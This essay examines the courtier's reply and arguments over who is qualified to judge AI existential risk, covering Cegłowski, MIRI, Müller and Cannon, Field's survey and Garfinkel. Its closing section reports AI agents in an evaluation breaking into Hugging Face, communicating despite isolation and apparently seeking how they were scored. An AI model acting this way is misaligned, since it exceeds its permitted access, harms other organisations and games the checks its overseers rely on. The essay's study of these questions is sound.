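In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (2019), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi defends his 2013 argument that appeals to expert opinion are weak. He reasons that such an appeal is weak unless an expert's judgement that a claim is true makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of how experts perform, including Philip Tetlock's work on political judgement, show that it doesn't.

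David Botting replied to Mizrahi that an expert's word can justify a tentative belief even where it can't justify a firm one. Mizrahi answered that this confuses how strongly someone believes a claim with how well the evidence supports it. Those are different things, but Botting's point still holds. If an expert's word raised the chance that a claim is true from 6 to 30 percent, the claim would still probably be false, but a reader would be foolish to ignore the change.

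Botting also said that experts who do no better than novices may still do better than chance. Mizrahi answers that novices are guessing, and that a guess is right half the time. A guess is right that often only when a question has two equally likely answers. In one of Goldman's examples, a doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and a patient who picked one at random would almost certainly be wrong.

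Even if Mizrahi is right, his argument counts only against a defender who relies on the experts' say-so. He notes that scientists usually establish results by experiment and observation, so his argument doesn't apply to a defender who cites an experiment.

### The price of reading

A critic can try to acquire the expertise he lacks, but that takes time. Feser was said to require six books and seven articles for one argument. At a book a fortnight, the books alone would take about three months. A commenter on *MacDonald takes down Feser's theology* jokingly asked how Feser could speak about other religions without having read as much on each of them. A critic could eventually finish Feser's list, but nobody could read that much about every view he rejects.

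Coyne says in *A flea goes after my credentials* (2015) that he had spent more than two years reading theology. Even so, shortly before his book *Faith versus Fact* came out, a man who signed himself a professor of philosophy at a Catholic university emailed to ask whether Coyne had "any training whatsoever in theology or philosophy". The email, which Coyne printed, did not identify a mistake. Coyne replied on his blog that biologists answer the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's claims about natural selection rather than dismissing them by asking for his training in evolution.

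One rude email doesn't show that theologians in general keep raising their demands. Its sender had seen a lecture and may not have known about the two years of private reading, but he was asking for something that no amount of such reading could supply.

A demand that a critic read more is fair if it is specific and limited enough to meet. For example, a defender can fairly ask a critic to read the chapter where an author answers the question of who made God, because the critic can read it in an evening and will know which part of his criticism it concerns. The demand is also fairer if the defender expects as much of people who agree with him. It is unfair if the reading list grows whenever the critic finishes it, or if the defender asks for a degree once the critic has read the books. The worst case is when the defender treats continued disagreement as proof that the critic hasn't understood.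 The critic can then qualify only by agreeing, just as only people who claimed to see the emperor's cloth could count as fit to judge it.

### Declining an argument you can't refute

Readers who can't spare the three months can instead keep their existing view, even when an argument against it seems convincing. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they wouldn't accept a conclusion even when they had a valid argument for it. Alexander partly defends such people. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then being convinced again by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't judge who was right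 in this field by how convinced he felt, and that he should ignore that feeling and keep to what he had believed before.

The same is true in the invented example, where an objection from a critic who hasn't read the literature has a 6 percent chance of being sound. If your inspection passes 90 percent of sound objections and 90 percent of unsound ones, the chance is still 6 percent after you inspect the objection.

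So a believer who can't answer the 747 argument may reasonably go on believing, and an atheist who can't find the mistake in *Five Proofs* may go on disbelieving. Neither has made a courtier's reply, so long as he says "I can't judge this" and doesn't say that the argument deserves no answer. But anyone who always sets aside arguments he can't judge will keep whatever mistakes he started with. Doing so is safest in a field like medicine, where he can rely on specialists with a record of curing people, whereas on one of Nguyen's islands he can only fall back on what he already thought.

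## Disputes over who is qualified to judge AI risk

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and others think this too unlikely to deserve much attention. People in each camp have told the other that it doesn't know enough to judge: those who worry say that sceptics haven't read the arguments, and sceptics answer that the people making them aren't AI experts. Some of these responses are examples of the courtier's reply, though the disputants don't use Myers's term.

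### A talk against superintelligence and two replies

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk to programmers in Zagreb. The talk, published on his blog Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), attacks the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Bostrom fears that a machine about as intelligent as a person could redesign itself, soon become far more intelligent than any of us, and pursue goals that leave no room for human beings. Cegłowski set out six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed, then argued against its conclusion in two ways.

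Some of Cegłowski's arguments took the inside view, which judges a claim by the arguments for it. He said Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, so a machine much cleverer than us might not be able to control us either. The smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft, so perhaps a superintelligent machine wouldn't do much.

His other arguments took the outside view, which judges a claim by the kind of people and movement that hold it. He imagined visitors in funny robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. Even if you can't refute them, you can tell from experience that they belong to a cult. He thought belief in superintelligence was similar, since it included an apocalypse and several routes to immortality. He also said that he was easily persuaded, and cited Scott Alexander's essay on learned helplessness as a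 reason not to trust his own sense of being convinced.

On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, someone defended the talk as a reason to demand a great deal of evidence before believing Bostrom. A commenter replied that the evidence existed, and added that readers who "haven't read all of Superintelligence and haven't read all of Less Wrong", and who perhaps can't evaluate arguments on their merits, "probably shouldn't have an opinion, one way or the other."

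In context this is milder than it sounds, because the commenter was excluding people who can't evaluate the arguments, whichever side they take. The advice is still too strict, since such people can form a tentative view from what specialists think.

The commenter also gave reasons for thinking the talk was bad, saying that Cegłowski had not considered how Bostrom would respond and might have spoken differently with Bostrom in the audience. The talk had opened with the physicists at Los Alamos who asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and the commenter pointed out that they had settled the question by calculation rather than mockery. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a risk because it sounds like science fiction, but it doesn't address Cegłowski's inside-view arguments, such as those about the cat and the roommate. On those arguments, the comment is a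 courtier's reply, because the commenter said that people worried about AI had explained why the counterarguments fail but gave none of the explanations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied in more detail. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) goes through 22 of his points in order. It answers the cat argument by saying that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, and that people are easier to persuade than cats because we act on abstract ideas. It answers the roommate argument by saying that engineers might be able to build an unambitious machine, but that companies have more to gain from machines that solve a wider range of problems. A reader can weigh these answers without reading Bostrom's book, so the reply easily passes the third of the five steps, which is to ask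 for the particular argument.

MIRI also corrected a detail. Cegłowski described Bostrom as saying that an AI would want to improve itself whatever its goals were, but Bostrom claimed only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals. The correction weakens Cegłowski's argument about the roommate, because a single lazy genius is a counterexample to a claim about all intelligent beings but not to a claim about many of them. It doesn't affect his argument about the cat.

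The reply ends with five propositions, one of which is that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence. According to the reply, giving up any of the five would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski, so the list shows critics which claims to dispute.

The two sides partly failed to address each other's points about the outside view. MIRI observed that many people have wrongly thought they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost his money. It said that once you have heard someone's arguments, his looking like a crank is no further evidence against him. But that helps only a reader who can judge the arguments, and Cegłowski had said that he didn't trust himself to do so.

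Such a reader can reasonably start from the outside view. But as another LessWrong commenter noted, an idea's resemblance to a doomsday cult should lower your confidence in it only once. Cegłowski's complaints about grandiosity, megalomania and religion overlap considerably, so they count for less than their number suggests. His learned helplessness also didn't justify calling superintelligence "a crazy idea".

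### Told to look harder

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined what they took to be the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens our existence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

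The two philosophers think the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that could escape all human control would need general intelligence, which on their view includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow unless "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout, and in that case at least one premise is false. They accept that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

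In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post on LessWrong, one of the paper's authors asked readers to catch anything it had missed. A commenter answered that valid arguments with plausible premises did exist, and that if the authors hadn't found them, "you haven't been looking hard enough or charitably enough". The commenter also suggested that they try to prove there is no such risk and see where the proof breaks down. This was sensible advice about method, but the authors said they had already tried to find the strongest argument in the literature, and they needed anyone who knew a better one to state it.

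An answer to their paper can be short. A machine might be able to reflect on its goals and still keep them, because it would use its present goals to judge any new ones. A mother can imagine not loving her children, but she would refuse a pill that made her stop loving them. If a machine could be like her in this respect, the same kind of intelligence might fit both premises. Müller and Cannon might reply that a machine capable of real reflection would eventually see that some goals are not worth having, which would at least give the two sides something definite to disagree about.

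It isn't always clear what a critic is supposed to read. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky had anticipated it in his early essays. Yudkowsky may well have had an answer, but the commenter gave only a link and didn't say what the answer was.

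A commenter on Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* gave a better reply. Newport, a computer scientist, doubted that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would lead to superintelligence. The commenter answered in one sentence that if they don't, researchers will look for another kind of AI that does.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptical case rigorously, and named Müller and Cannon as an exception. They still took sceptics' arguments from interviews and opinion pieces, wrote them out as premises and conclusions, and tested the premises. One such argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, partly by driving up hype and investment. They found no evidence that such talk had driven up investment, and thought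 it more likely that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

### "The people who should really know"

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. The subtitle referred to the experts as "the people who should really know". Bostrom had cited surveys of AI researchers in his book, so Etzioni ran his own poll. He reported that 67.5 percent of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded that few experts saw a threat.

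The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had polled researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, not on whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. In Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

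They complained mainly that Etzioni had not addressed the book's argument. Bostrom was arguing about what a superintelligent machine might do, and had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near, so a poll about dates could not refute him, whoever answered it. Etzioni didn't address the argument in his published response either. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that scientists should assess the risk using data, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

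Etzioni was right that AI researchers are worth asking, since they probably know more than a philosopher does about how fast their field is moving. But in 2016 nobody had built a machine more intelligent than its designers, so nobody had a record of predicting how one would behave.

Dafoe and Russell also appealed to authority, listing Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks. That is a fair answer to the claim, made in a headline, that experts aren't worried, but it does little to show that the worry is justified. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but not how often that happens.

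Critics also bring up the personalities of people who worry about AI risk. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that there is a lot to say about Yudkowsky as a person, but treats discussing it as a waste of time when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

It would help to know whether sceptics are less well read. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Field asked respondents how well they knew several concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine trying to make paperclips and one trying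 to cure cancer would both do better if nobody switched them off, and both could use more money and computers.

Only 21 percent knew this idea well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it, but about 16 percent more knew a little about it and others had heard the name.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity go with only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Field also asked how well respondents knew scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

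Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who read about AI safety may have done so because they were already worried about AI. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey. Safety researchers tend to know the terms and to worry, so this small group could account for much of the weak correlation between the two. Experts interested in the subject may also have been more likely to respond.

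The questions also tested vocabulary, which is not quite the same as understanding. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term for the argument that predicts this.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of them measurably changed people's views. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to read more. But only 87 people continued past the readings, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, and a whole book might be more persuasive than a short excerpt.

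A sceptic could use the same survey against the safety researchers, who knew somewhat less than other respondents about machine learning, particularly its harder topics. If ignorance of safety theory explains scepticism, perhaps ignorance of machine learning explains the worry. Neither explanation would show who is right. People who know a lot about astrological house systems are presumably more likely than most to believe in astrology, but their belief isn't evidence that astrology is true.

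### A critic who had done the reading

Ben Garfinkel's doubts about AI risk arguments could not be dismissed as ignorance, because he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the time. In a long interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that the best-known arguments in AI safety had gaps, though he wanted the field to keep growing.

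Garfinkel dismissed the objection that a really intelligent machine would know better than to turn us all into paperclips. He accepted that a machine could in principle pursue a bizarre goal very effectively. But he doubted the inference some people draw from this, that since most of the goals a machine could have would lead it to do harm, the machine we build will probably do harm. He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, yet we don't expect planes to fly with their windows open. To predict what engineers will build, we have to look at how they choose among the possibilities. Someone worried about AI could answer that engineers can't see what an AI is trying to do as easily as they can see an open window.

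He also doubted that a single system would suddenly leap far ahead of all the others, a scenario common in the classic arguments, and put the chance below 10 percent. As far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* did not directly argue for a sudden leap over gradual progress, and he had learned the case for it mostly from conversations and scattered paragraphs. One person had told him that he was giving these arguments too little weight just because nobody had written them up properly. That objection has some merit, because an argument can be sound before anyone publishes it, but it is unfair to fault a critic for not having read it before then.

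Garfinkel is only one person, and the introduction to the interview says that very few sceptical experts had worked through the arguments point by point, so Field may be right about many sceptics. But Garfinkel found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first came across them, and reading the literature closely left him with more doubts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". On 2 June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his talk to new readers and quoted that remark without its last four words. The omission matters because those words limited his claim to the technology available when he gave the talk, ten years earlier.

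The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

Garfinkel had expected something like this. In 2020 he said that if AI improved gradually, systems would "mess up in ways that aren't, let's say, world-destroying" before any could do worse. He thought such failures would give people a chance to notice problems and learn to fix them.

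Someone who worries about AI can point out that the agents broke into another organisation's systems to get something that would help them with a test, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. A sceptic can answer that the agents seem to have been seeking information about their scores, not power over anyone, and that better security might have stopped them. The break-in doesn't settle whether a much more capable system could do something similar and cause a catastrophe. But a reader who hasn't read Bostrom's book can still check both sides' claims about the agents against METR's report.
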